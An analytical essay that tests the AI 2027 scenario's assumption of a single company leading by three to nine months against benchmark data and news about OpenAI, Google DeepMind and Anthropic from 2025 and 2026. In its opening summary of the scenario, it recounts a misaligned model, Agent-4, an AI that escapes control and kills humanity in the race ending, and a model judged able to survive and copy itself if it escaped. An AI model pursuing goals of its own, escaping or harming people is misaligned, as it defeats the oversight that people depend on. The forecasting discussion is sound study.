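# Did any AI developer hold the lead that AI 2027 gave OpenBrain? The frontier in 2025 and 2026

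## What AI 2027 assumed about its leading company

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the near future of artificial intelligence (AI), written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published it in April 2025. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of increasingly capable AI models and uses each one to speed up the research behind the next. By the end of 2027 it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. OpenBrain leads throughout. *AI 2027* puts its competitors three to nine months behind, and much of the plot depends on that gap.

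The main real-world candidates for OpenBrain's place have been OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude). Elon Musk's xAI has also claimed that place. Almost all of the story's 2025 and 2026 period has now passed, so we can check whether any of these companies ever had a lead like OpenBrain's.

Kokotajlo, the best known of the forecasters, is a former OpenAI researcher who in 2021 wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a forecast of the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), a post on Alexander's blog, is partly a tribute to how much of that forecast came true, with some exceptions (Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022). For the new scenario, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They wrote one period at a time until they reached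 an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can do, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those they tried to give it. A committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending they do, and the resulting AI eventually kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending they return to systems they can monitor, and end up with a superintelligence that serves the committee. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the other because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same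 premises. They do not recommend either course.

AI 2027 introduces OpenBrain in a parenthesis as a fictional company, used "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and assumes that the others are "3–9 months behind". It also represents China's leading developer with a fictional company, DeepCent, and leaves the other American developers unnamed.

### How far ahead, and when

AI 2027 uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to express how much OpenBrain's own models speed up its research and development. The multiplier is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier in early 2026 is 1.5, so the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take to run, so a tool for writing code ten times faster does not by itself give a multiplier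 of 10. It excludes growth in computing power, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of all AI progress. If half of progress runs at *m* times its normal speed and the other half at normal speed, the total runs at (*m* + 1)/2 times normal. That is 1.25 for a multiplier of 1.5, and 5.5 for a multiplier of 10, for which AI 2027 gives about 5.

The multiplier compares OpenBrain's rate of progress with what it would be without AI. Readers could easily mistake it for a comparison with rivals, because AI 2027 adds in the same sentence that OpenBrain is also progressing faster than its competitors. AI 2027 does not specify how much faster.

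The table sets out the story's claims about the lead in order. Agent-0 to Agent-4 are OpenBrain's successive models.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's models | Where the rivals stand | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-0 on sale, Agent-1 in internal use | 3 to 9 months behind | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 goes on sale in response to rivals | Several public models match or beat Agent-0, including one that anyone can download | 1.5 |
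| Mid-2026 | Improved versions of Agent-1 | DeepCent about six months behind | Not given |
| Late 2026 | Agent-1-mini, ten times cheaper than Agent-1 | Apparently catching up, until Agent-1-mini comes out | Not given |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, unreleased | No new figure | 3 |
| February and March 2027 | Agent-3, unreleased | China steals Agent-2 | 4 |
| June and July 2027 | Agent-3 in internal use, Agent-3-mini on sale | Other American companies' new models approach OpenBrain's January coder | 10 |
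| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | DeepCent two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 | 25 |
| September and October 2027 | Agent-4, unreleased | DeepCent still two months behind | 50 |

The opening figure, "3–9 months", is the loosest of these. It could describe a spread, with the nearest rival three months behind and the weakest serious one nine, or it could express the authors' uncertainty about a single gap. Either way, the closest competitor is at least three months behind. AI 2027 gives no footnote or calculation for the figure. It does say that its picture of 2025 and 2026 relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, but those trends are for the field's best models and do not show how far apart the companies are.

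In AI 2027, OpenBrain's lead depends on a model it has not yet released. Its best public model in late 2025 is Agent-0, which several competitors have matched by early 2026. By then OpenBrain is already using Agent-1 privately, and it can regain the public lead by releasing it. Anyone who tests the assumption on public models alone will therefore tend to find a closer race than AI 2027 assumed.

The same complication affects July 2027. The trailing American companies' new products approach what OpenBrain's model could do in January, which suggests a gap of a little over six months. But this compares released products with a model that OpenBrain had kept internal. *AI 2027* notes in a footnote that developers often take a few months to get from internal results to a release. If the trailing companies have a similar delay, their best unreleased models may be only three or four months behind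 OpenBrain's, near the bottom of the original range.

AI 2027 does offer some evidence for DeepCent's distance from the lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released o1, and the two were about equally good. AI 2027 argues that the true gap was wider than a month, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for a long time and would have had something comparable to R1 a few months before o1 came out. Extending that gap to six months is a judgment call. In the scenario, DeepCent closes much of the gap at once in February 2027, when Chinese spies copy Agent-2's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. AI 2027 does not say how far behind this leaves DeepCent. The two-month figure first appears in August, by which point DeepCent is working at about half of OpenBrain's pace and the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

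In AI 2027, OpenBrain's nearest competitor by the summer of 2027 is DeepCent, a Chinese company with a stolen model. The other American developers are further behind, even though together they have far more computing power than DeepCent.

### What the lead does in the plot

In the story, OpenBrain releases a major model when rivals get close and otherwise feels little pressure to. It sells Agent-1 after competitors match Agent-0, and Agent-3-mini after they approach the coding model it had in January. It keeps the full Agent-2 and Agent-3 for internal use. OpenBrain's official reason for holding back Agent-2 is safety, since tests suggest that the model could survive and copy itself if it escaped. AI 2027 puts quotation marks around "responsibly" when describing this decision, and adds that the company would rather concentrate on its own research anyway. About 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 government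 officials know what Agent-2 can do, as do spies. A company with an equally capable rival would risk losing customers and investors by keeping its best work to itself. OpenBrain can rely on sales of an older model for half a year because nobody else is selling a better one.

The lead also gives OpenBrain influence with the President. In February 2027 the company shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI safety institute. In return, according to a footnote, it can hope for less red tape, help with security, protection from state laws, and perhaps action to slow its competitors. By July the trailing companies are asking for regulation to hold OpenBrain back, but the President has already taken its side. A month later officials draft a plan to seize those companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened.

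AI 2027 forks over a decision about Agent-4. In September the safety team wants to stop using it and return to Agent-3. Opponents argue that DeepCent is "just two months behind" and that a pause could give China the lead. Nobody mentions that another American company might move ahead in the meantime. If two or three American developers were level, a pause by one would give the lead to another of them first, and the government would have several companies to restrain.

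### Three claims about one company

Saying that OpenBrain is ahead amounts to making three claims, and the record could support one of them without the others.

AI 2027 assumes, first, that at any given date one company has the best models across the board. This would be false if one developer were best at writing software, another were best at mathematics or science, and no sensible way of combining their scores put either clearly ahead.

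AI 2027 also assumes that the leader is months ahead of the next company. A field with an obvious leader would not meet this assumption if rivals matched every release three weeks later. Withholding Agent-2 for half a year depends on this assumption more than on the other two.

And the leader stays the same, from late 2025 to the end of 2027. The authors could answer that OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so that a change at the top would not count against them. For the general shape of the race that seems fair. It fits less well with the mechanism of the story, in which Agent-1 helps to train Agent-2, Agent-2 does much of the research that leads to Agent-3, and the company with the best model gets the next one sooner because of it. If first place passes from company to company every few months, then the newest leader reached the top without having had the previous best model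 to work with. Having it cannot have been decisive. (Whether it would become decisive with much stronger models is another matter.)

### Objections, and the authors' own verdict

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the most direct objection in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives his own views and not the institute's. He admired the scenario and shared its authors' alarm, but he called the idea of one front-runner with competitors three or more months behind "very wrong". He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "largely within spitting distance of each other", and he expected all three to have something like Agent-1 by the end of 2025, if only internally. He predicted that in January 2027 competing models in training would be less than two months behind the best.

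Harms's reason was what he called slipstream effects, in which the companies behind benefit from the one in front. Researchers take what they know to new employers or talk about it at parties. Companies publish some results, and spies steal some of what isn't published. He pointed out that OpenAI had already lost a clear lead once. He also doubted that a leader could keep its best models private for long, since developers need releases to attract staff and investors. He guessed that if OpenAI had an unreleased Agent-2 in January 2027, Google would be about to launch an equivalent by May, and OpenAI would release its own to draw attention away from Google's.

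Kokotajlo conceded much of this in the discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that the team's wargames treat the companies separately, and that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as more "neck-and-neck" than before. He still thought one leader was a reasonable guess for later years, because OpenAI had faltered and regression to the mean would again give some company a lead of a couple of months. This is a fairly weak defense. It assumes that the industry normally has a clear leader, and the available example is OpenAI's own early dominance. A couple of months is also shorter than the minimum lead of three months that the scenario started from.

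In August 2025 the blogger SE Gyges criticized the assumption on different grounds, in an essay that LessWrong readers discussed under the title *AGI probably not 2027* (2025). Gyges took OpenBrain to be a thinly disguised OpenAI and complained that AI 2027 had left OpenAI's American competitors out of the story. Gyges thought the omission was convenient, because an investor would have to believe in a lead of three to nine months to back OpenAI over Anthropic or Google, and such a lead is almost impossible to prove or disprove. Gyges did not think that OpenAI had paid for the scenario, and acknowledged that Kokotajlo had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left, but suspected that he still saw the industry as an OpenAI insider would.

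AI 2027's choice of a single front-runner was a forecast, and it can be wrong. OpenBrain has been defended as a composite that lets the scenario tell one story without accusing a real company of anything, but two fictional American companies would have hidden the real names just as well. One participant in the *AGI probably not 2027* thread said it was a misreading, possibly a hostile one, to identify OpenBrain with OpenAI, but also found it striking that one American developer should pull so far ahead that the Chinese matter more than its domestic rivals. One of the scenario's authors wrote there that he disagreed with most of Gyges's criticisms. To say that the scenario "erased" the trailing companies is too strong, since they release models, lobby the government and come close to losing their datacenters.

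In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its text for 2025 passage by passage. The group estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions, such as benchmark scores and revenue, was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. It judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but the lead was an exception. "The race appears to be closer than we predicted", the group wrote, "more like a 0-2 month lead" among the top American companies.

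The new range for late 2025 is zero to two months, entirely below the old one, which started at three. Because the new range includes zero, there may have been no leader at all. The new estimate doesn't name a leading company, and a reader asked in the comments how the forecast could be graded without saying who was ahead. The same reader doubted that anyone was, because the companies had come to specialize in different things.

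The verdict covers only 2025. It came too early to take into account whether a real company would pull well ahead of its rivals in late 2026, as OpenBrain does. It was also a judgment. The AI Futures Project post includes a worked estimate for the 65% but not for the 0 to 2 months, and it does not specify which models the comparison covered or whether it included unreleased ones.

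## How to measure a lead in months

An estimate of a lead in months depends heavily on the method. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, was about two months ahead of its rivals by one reasonable measure and seven months ahead by another.

Three measures are useful here. Time at the top is how long a model or company has the best score, whatever the size of its advantage. Margin in months is the score gap between the leader and its best rival on a given date, divided by the frontier's usual monthly gain. The frontier here means the best released models, because unreleased ones rarely have public scores. Catch-up time is the time from the leader's release to the release of the first rival model that matches its score.

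AI 2027's "3–9 months behind" could be a margin or a catch-up time. If every company improved at the same steady pace, the two would be equal. In practice, companies release models at irregular intervals and the improvements vary in size, so the two can differ widely. How long a company stays first is a poor measure of how far behind its rivals are, since it could lead for a year without ever being more than a week ahead. It is relevant to AI 2027's other claim, that the leader stays the same.

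### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures trends in AI, publishes the most useful data for this purpose. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale. A single benchmark is not much help in following a race over two years, because it cannot separate models that all score near 0% or all score near 100%. Different models have also taken different tests. Ho and colleagues proposed a solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using statistics similar to those that let examiners compare students who sat different exams. (One use they had in mind was to detect a sudden acceleration from automated AI research, for which they cited AI 2027.)

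In the ECI, each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* has an example with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a steep slope, rises from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a shallow slope, it rises only from 39% to 59%.

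Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, from the scores alone. A new benchmark, or a new result on an old one, can therefore change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Those two have no error range because they define the scale, but every other model gets a 90% range around its score. To qualify, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%.

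To convert a lead from points to months, we need to know how fast the frontier usually moves. Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that each had the best score on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its data of September 1, 2026, the line rises by 14 points a year, or about 1.2 a month. At that rate, AI 2027's lead of three to nine months would be 3.5 to 10.5 points, and the AI Futures Project's later figure of zero to two months would be 0 to 2.3 points. These are small differences on any single test. One month of progress adds about 6 percentage points in the middle of ARC-AGI's range, and about 2 on WeirdML.

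The conversion is rough. The rate of 14 points a year applies to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Older kinds of model improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate a two-point gap would equal four months rather than a little under two.

The error ranges are also large compared with the leads. Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.48 and a 90% range from 159.33 to 165.76, which spans five and a half months of progress. Some of that error probably shifts the scores of neighboring models in the same direction, so the gap between two models may be more certain than either score, but the data include ranges only for individual scores. With this much error, the index should be able to detect a nine-month lead but can barely distinguish a two-month lead from a tie.

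A single scale also hides specialization. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions for subjects such as math and software engineering, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimate each model's score from the relevant benchmarks alone. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra also set a record of 170 in math, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. At 14 points a year, OpenAI led by just under two months in general and Anthropic led by about two and a half months in software engineering. The software figure may be more relevant because OpenBrain's models do AI research, although research involves more than programming.

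Epoch AI acknowledges other weaknesses of general scores. A highly specialized model can get a low ECI despite being excellent in its field. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and they choose which results to report. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which helps with selective reporting but not with tuning.

### What o3's lead was worth

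OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025. The best rival at its release was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o3 scores 147.06 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.63. Dividing the 2.43-point gap by the monthly rate gives a margin of 2.1 months.

The margin soon shrank. An updated Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced it to about one month in early June. On July 9 xAI released Grok 4, which has a score of 146.91, only 0.15 points below o3. The frontier usually gains that much in four days. (OpenAI had released the slightly better o3-pro by then, so as a company it was still half a month ahead.)

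The lead that began with o3 is longer when measured by company than by model. o3 itself had the best score for 55 days, until o3-pro replaced it. OpenAI had the best score for 216 days, with o3, o3-pro and then two versions of GPT-5, until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18.

Catch-up time is even less stable. No rival's score reached o3's until Gemini 3 Pro, seven months after o3's release. But Grok 4 scored only 0.15 points lower in July, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.13 lower in September. The 90% ranges for o3 (145.34 to 148.51) and Grok 4 (145.27 to 148.54) are practically identical. Counting Grok 4 as a match reduces the catch-up time to 12 weeks.

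Earlier versions of the same index would have given 12 weeks without any such allowance. Epoch AI's scores from around December 2025 put Grok 4 ahead of o3 by 147.42 to 146.76, and the scores behind its July 2026 study of leads tied them at 147.10. The figure becomes seven months only in the September data, because of a difference far too small to mean anything.

Twelve weeks is the fairer number, but rounding only partly explains the seven months. Between the end of March and the end of September 2025, the best score among OpenAI's rivals rose 2.3 points, from 144.63 to 146.93, when the usual rate would have added seven. Gemini 3 Pro then added six points at once. A margin in months measures how long a rival would need to close the gap at the frontier's usual rate, and for much of 2025 OpenAI's rivals improved more slowly than that.

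### How long leads last

In July 2026 Epoch AI published a study of how long each ECI record had lasted since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Another 17 models had held it by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

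*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", but this count overstates how often one company overtook another. It includes every time a company replaced its own best model, as OpenAI did with o3-pro. It also includes tiny improvements, such as GPT-5 Pro's 0.29-point lead over GPT-5 in the September data. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

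In the September data, first place passed to a new model 11 times between January 2025 and September 1, 2026, but to a different company only five times. OpenAI led at the start of the period. The margins in the table use the rate of 14 points a year.

| Company taking first place | Model | Date | Margin that day | Company's time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 31, 2025 | 1.7 months | 16 days |
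| OpenAI | o3 | April 16, 2025 | 2.1 months | 216 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 2.4 months | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 1.7 months | 180 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | 0.7 months | 84 days by September 1 |

OpenAI had the best public score on this index for about 80% of those 20 months, which is closer to AI 2027's picture than a median of seven weeks suggests. The margins fit AI 2027 less well, since none of the five reaches three months. However, each was measured on the day a company took the lead, when it had often only just overtaken the previous leader. A company can widen its margin by releasing again before its rivals do, as OpenAI did in the spring of 2026.

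The last row of the table depends on when Epoch AI calculated the scores. In the data for the July study, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.29 and Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, so Epoch AI named GPT-5.5 Pro as the current leader. In the September data, Fable 5 has 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.71. The models had not changed, but Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven new benchmarks for the index in the same week as the study. By the September scores, Anthropic took first place with Fable 5 a month before Epoch AI published the study, but by the July scores it did not take first place with that model.

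Epoch AI says that such revisions are rarely large enough to shuffle the rankings significantly. That is probably true of the list as a whole, but the top models were so close that a relative shift of about one point changed which company led. The revision turned an OpenAI lead of about a week into an Anthropic lead of about three weeks. In both versions, neither company had a lead like OpenBrain's on the day Fable 5 came out.

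### Other yardsticks

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. METR also gives an 80% horizon. The measure is based on over a hundred software tasks, so it is close to the work that matters most in AI 2027, but it would not show a large lead in math or biology.

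One of the time horizon's main developers explained in a note for METR (2026) that it refers to the amount of human labor a model can replace, though readers often take it to mean how long an AI can work on its own. The developer also warned that people overstate the metric's precision. Few tasks in METR's set are still hard for the best models, so the estimates now depend more on the choice of statistical method. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modeling mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

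Time horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, doubling about every three and a half months. At that pace, a 20% correction equals a little over a month of growth. If such a correction affected one company's model and not its rival's, it could create or remove half of a two-month lead.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from an independent testing company, is simpler than the ECI. Each model's score is a weighted average of its results in four categories, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The tests are mostly text and in English, with separate rankings for visual reasoning, speech and other languages. People choose the weights, whereas in the ECI each benchmark's importance is inferred from the data. The index's advantage is that every ranked model takes the same tests under the same conditions, and some of those tests are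 secret. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% to make the index harder to game. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because the best models had nearly mastered it.

Revisions like this make it hard to measure a lead in months, because the scores before and after are on different scales. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first on August 6, with a score of 63. On September 9 it ranked the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra joint first, with 53. Because the scale had changed, the ten-point drop doesn't mean the models got worse. The index is better for ranking models on a particular day than for measuring a lead over time.

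Even then the Artificial Analysis index often disagrees with the ECI. Artificial Analysis had Opus 5 first in August, while Epoch AI's data of September 1 have Fable 5 first and Opus 5 a little behind GPT-5.5 Pro. In September Artificial Analysis had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied, while Epoch AI had Astra two points ahead. By November 17 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked it second to Claude Fable 5.2, though it came first in several individual tests, including robotics and building interactive 3D scenes.

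Other rankings, such as LMArena, rely on user votes. A user enters a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Under the standard chess formula, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, so a model can rank first even though users prefer its rival's answer almost half the time. Votes reflect what people ask for, which fixed tests may not. But voters tend to reward style as well as substance, and few can judge a long proof or check a thousand lines of code. Epoch AI leaves these ratings out of the ECI because its method needs scores from 0 to 1.

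None of these rankings measures how useful a model would be to a company trying to automate its own research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. If no model can yet do the job, a benchmark lead of a month or two may make little difference to the speed of research.

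### Expensive versions and unreleased models

OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version, which uses more computing power on each question and costs much more. (Google's "Pro" is just the name of its main model.) Many of the ECI records belong to these versions, so leaving them out changes the margins considerably. In the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71 and the standard GPT-5.5 scores 158.67, a gap equivalent to 2.6 months even though both were released on the same day. When Claude Fable 5 came out, its lead was 0.7 months over GPT-5.5 Pro and 3.3 months over the standard GPT-5.5. The longer lead would be inside AI 2027's range.

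The same companies would have led without the Pro versions, but one change of leader would be very doubtful. OpenAI regained first place from Google in December 2025 by two points with GPT-5.2 Pro, but by only a quarter of a point with the standard GPT-5.2.

It is probably best to include expensive versions of models, such as the Pro versions, but check whether the result depends on them. AI 2027 is about the most capable model in existence, whatever it costs to run, so the Pro versions belong in the comparison. But a company that wants thousands of copies of a model working on its research has to care about the cost of each. The label "Pro" is also a crude guide to cost. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, neither of them a Pro version, tied in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

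Unreleased models, on which OpenBrain's lead depends, are harder for outsiders to measure. METR's regularly updated list covers public models. The spreadsheet behind Epoch AI's July study lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public, but gives no ECI score for it. Developers do have internal measurements. According to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Scores from that version are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores.

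A company may also have a model well before releasing it. Epoch AI's spreadsheet lists o3 as published on December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced it, almost four months before customers could use it. (The version that went on sale may not have been identical.) If we count from the announcement, Grok 4 took more than six months to match o3 instead of 12 weeks, and Gemini 3 Pro took 11 months instead of seven. But xAI and Google must also have had their models for some time before releasing them. The true gap between the companies depends on the difference between their delays and OpenAI's, and none of the companies publishes its delays.

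## OpenAI and Google in 2025

At the start of 2025 OpenAI had the kind of lead that AI 2027 gave OpenBrain. Its o1 model, released on December 17, 2024, scores 142.67 on the ECI in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The best rival model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 135.16. The 7.5-point gap equals 6.4 months of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year. The score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is very uncertain, but even the top of its error range is 3.4 months of progress below the bottom of o1's. OpenAI also had a better model on the way, o3, which it announced three days after releasing o1.

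This lead lasted about five weeks. The Chinese company DeepSeek cut the lead to two and a half months when it released R1 on January 20. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut it to less than one month in late February, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended it on March 31. AI 2027 came out in April. Anyone who had formed their view of the race over the winter had some reason to expect one company to be half a year ahead.

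The table compares OpenAI's best public model with the best one from any rival. A minus sign means that OpenAI was behind.

| From | OpenAI's best | Best rival | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | o1, 142.67 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 135.16 | 7.51 | 6.4 |
| January 20, 2025 | o1, 142.67 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.72 | 2.95 | 2.5 |
| February 24 | o1, 142.67 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 141.80 | 0.87 | 0.7 |
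| March 31 | o1, 142.67 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | −1.96 | −1.7 |
| April 16 | o3, 147.06 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.63 | 2.43 | 2.1 |
| June 10 | o3-pro, 147.51 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version), 145.84 | 1.67 | 1.4 |
| July 9 | o3-pro, 147.51 | Grok 4, 146.91 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| August 7 | GPT-5, 150.00 | Grok 4, 146.91 | 3.09 | 2.6 |
| October 7 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 146.93 | 3.36 | 2.9 |
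| November 18 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.29 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | −2.77 | −2.4 |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.07 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.06 | 2.01 | 1.7 |

### Seven months in first place

OpenAI's lead averaged 2.4 points, or 2.1 months, over the 216 days it spent in first place from April. The lead was smallest in July, after xAI released Grok 4, and largest in October and November, after the release of GPT-5 Pro.

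OpenAI stayed first for so long, despite its small margin, because its rivals nearly caught up with o3 but got no further. In August, GPT-5 added 2.5 points and turned the near tie into a clear lead.

OpenAI was slow in this period too. It gained 3.2 points in the almost six months between o3 and GPT-5 Pro, just under half the usual rate. o3 had been more than a point above Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier. By mid-November the best public model was 3.7 points below the line, or about three months behind the trend. OpenAI was leading a field that had slowed down, and the next company to release a model on the trend line would pass it.

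### Gemini 3 Pro

That company was Google. OpenAI's margin over its best rival on November 17, and Google's margin over OpenAI a day later, were

$$\frac{150.29 - 146.93}{14/12} = 2.9 \text{ months} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{153.06 - 150.29}{14/12} = 2.4 \text{ months}$$

The results are almost the same, 2.9 and 2.5 months, when calculated from the scores behind Epoch AI's July 2026 study. However, GPT-5.2 Pro's December lead over Gemini 3 Pro falls from 1.7 months to 1.1.

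In March, Google was 5.6 months behind OpenAI until Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. On November 17 it was 3.8 months behind, and its position was worse than that figure suggests, because Anthropic and xAI also had better models than Gemini 2.5 Pro by then. Twice in one year, a single release took Google from a gap that would be normal for a trailing company in AI 2027 to first place.

Yet Google progressed at an ordinary rate between those two releases. It gained 8.4 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March to Gemini 3 Pro in November, or about 13 a year, and released most of that gain on one day. Some of OpenAI's autumn lead over Google must therefore have come from the timing of releases, because Google was developing a much better model while customers were still using the old one.

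Palazzolo (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Warns of ‘Headwinds’ From Resurgent Google*, reported for the technology news site The Information that OpenAI's researchers had heard of a new Google model that seemed to have overtaken theirs in how it was developed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote a memo telling staff that he expected "rough" vibes for a while and some economic headwinds, but that "we are catching up fast". Palazzolo's article, published on 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 Pro came out, dates the memo to October. A later article in *Fortune* dates it to late November, which can't be right if Palazzolo had already quoted it on the 20th. Altman was therefore telling employees that OpenAI was behind in the same month that its public margin was at its highest since the winter.

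According to The Decoder's account of the memo, Altman praised Google's work on pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. OpenAI had reportedly struggled with pretraining. While developing GPT-5, it found that some improvements stopped working as the model got larger, and it had come to rely more on teaching models to reason. The AI Futures Project repeats a common guess among outsiders that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were all built on the same pretrained model. If so, OpenAI spent its seven months in first place improving a pretrained model from 2024, which would help to explain why it gained so little.

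### The code red

On Monday, December 1, Altman sent another memo, declaring a "code red". Google had declared its own three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites people who knew of the memo, who described a "surge" of work on ChatGPT that would delay other projects such as advertising and autonomous agents. The priorities were speed, reliability and personalization, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Fortune (2025) also listed an expanded shopping service among the delayed projects, and noted that OpenAI had been counting on several of them for revenue.

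Keegan, in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*, relays a stronger version from *The Wall Street Journal*, in which Altman told teams to pause work on AGI and on the video app Sora. The other reports describe a narrower shift, so "pause" may overstate it. Even a narrower shift would be a reversal, because in the earlier memo Altman had wanted most of the research team to stay focused on superintelligence and on "very ambitious bets", even if OpenAI fell "temporarily behind in the current regime". The Decoder thought that these bets probably included automating AI research. That is almost exactly OpenBrain's strategy. Within two weeks of Gemini 3 Pro's release, however, OpenAI was moving people to its chatbot.

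OpenAI had financial reasons to do so. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, wrote that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion while spending more than it earned. Google had produced over $70 billion in free cash flow in the previous four quarters, by Palazzolo's figures. ChatGPT was still well ahead in use, with 800 million weekly users against Gemini's 650 million monthly users, but OpenAI's investors had paid for a company they expected to dominate.

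The memo also promised that a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests would come out the following week. 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 on December 9, sooner than expected. Some employees reportedly asked for more time (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*). GPT-5.2 came out on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1, which had come out three months after GPT-5.

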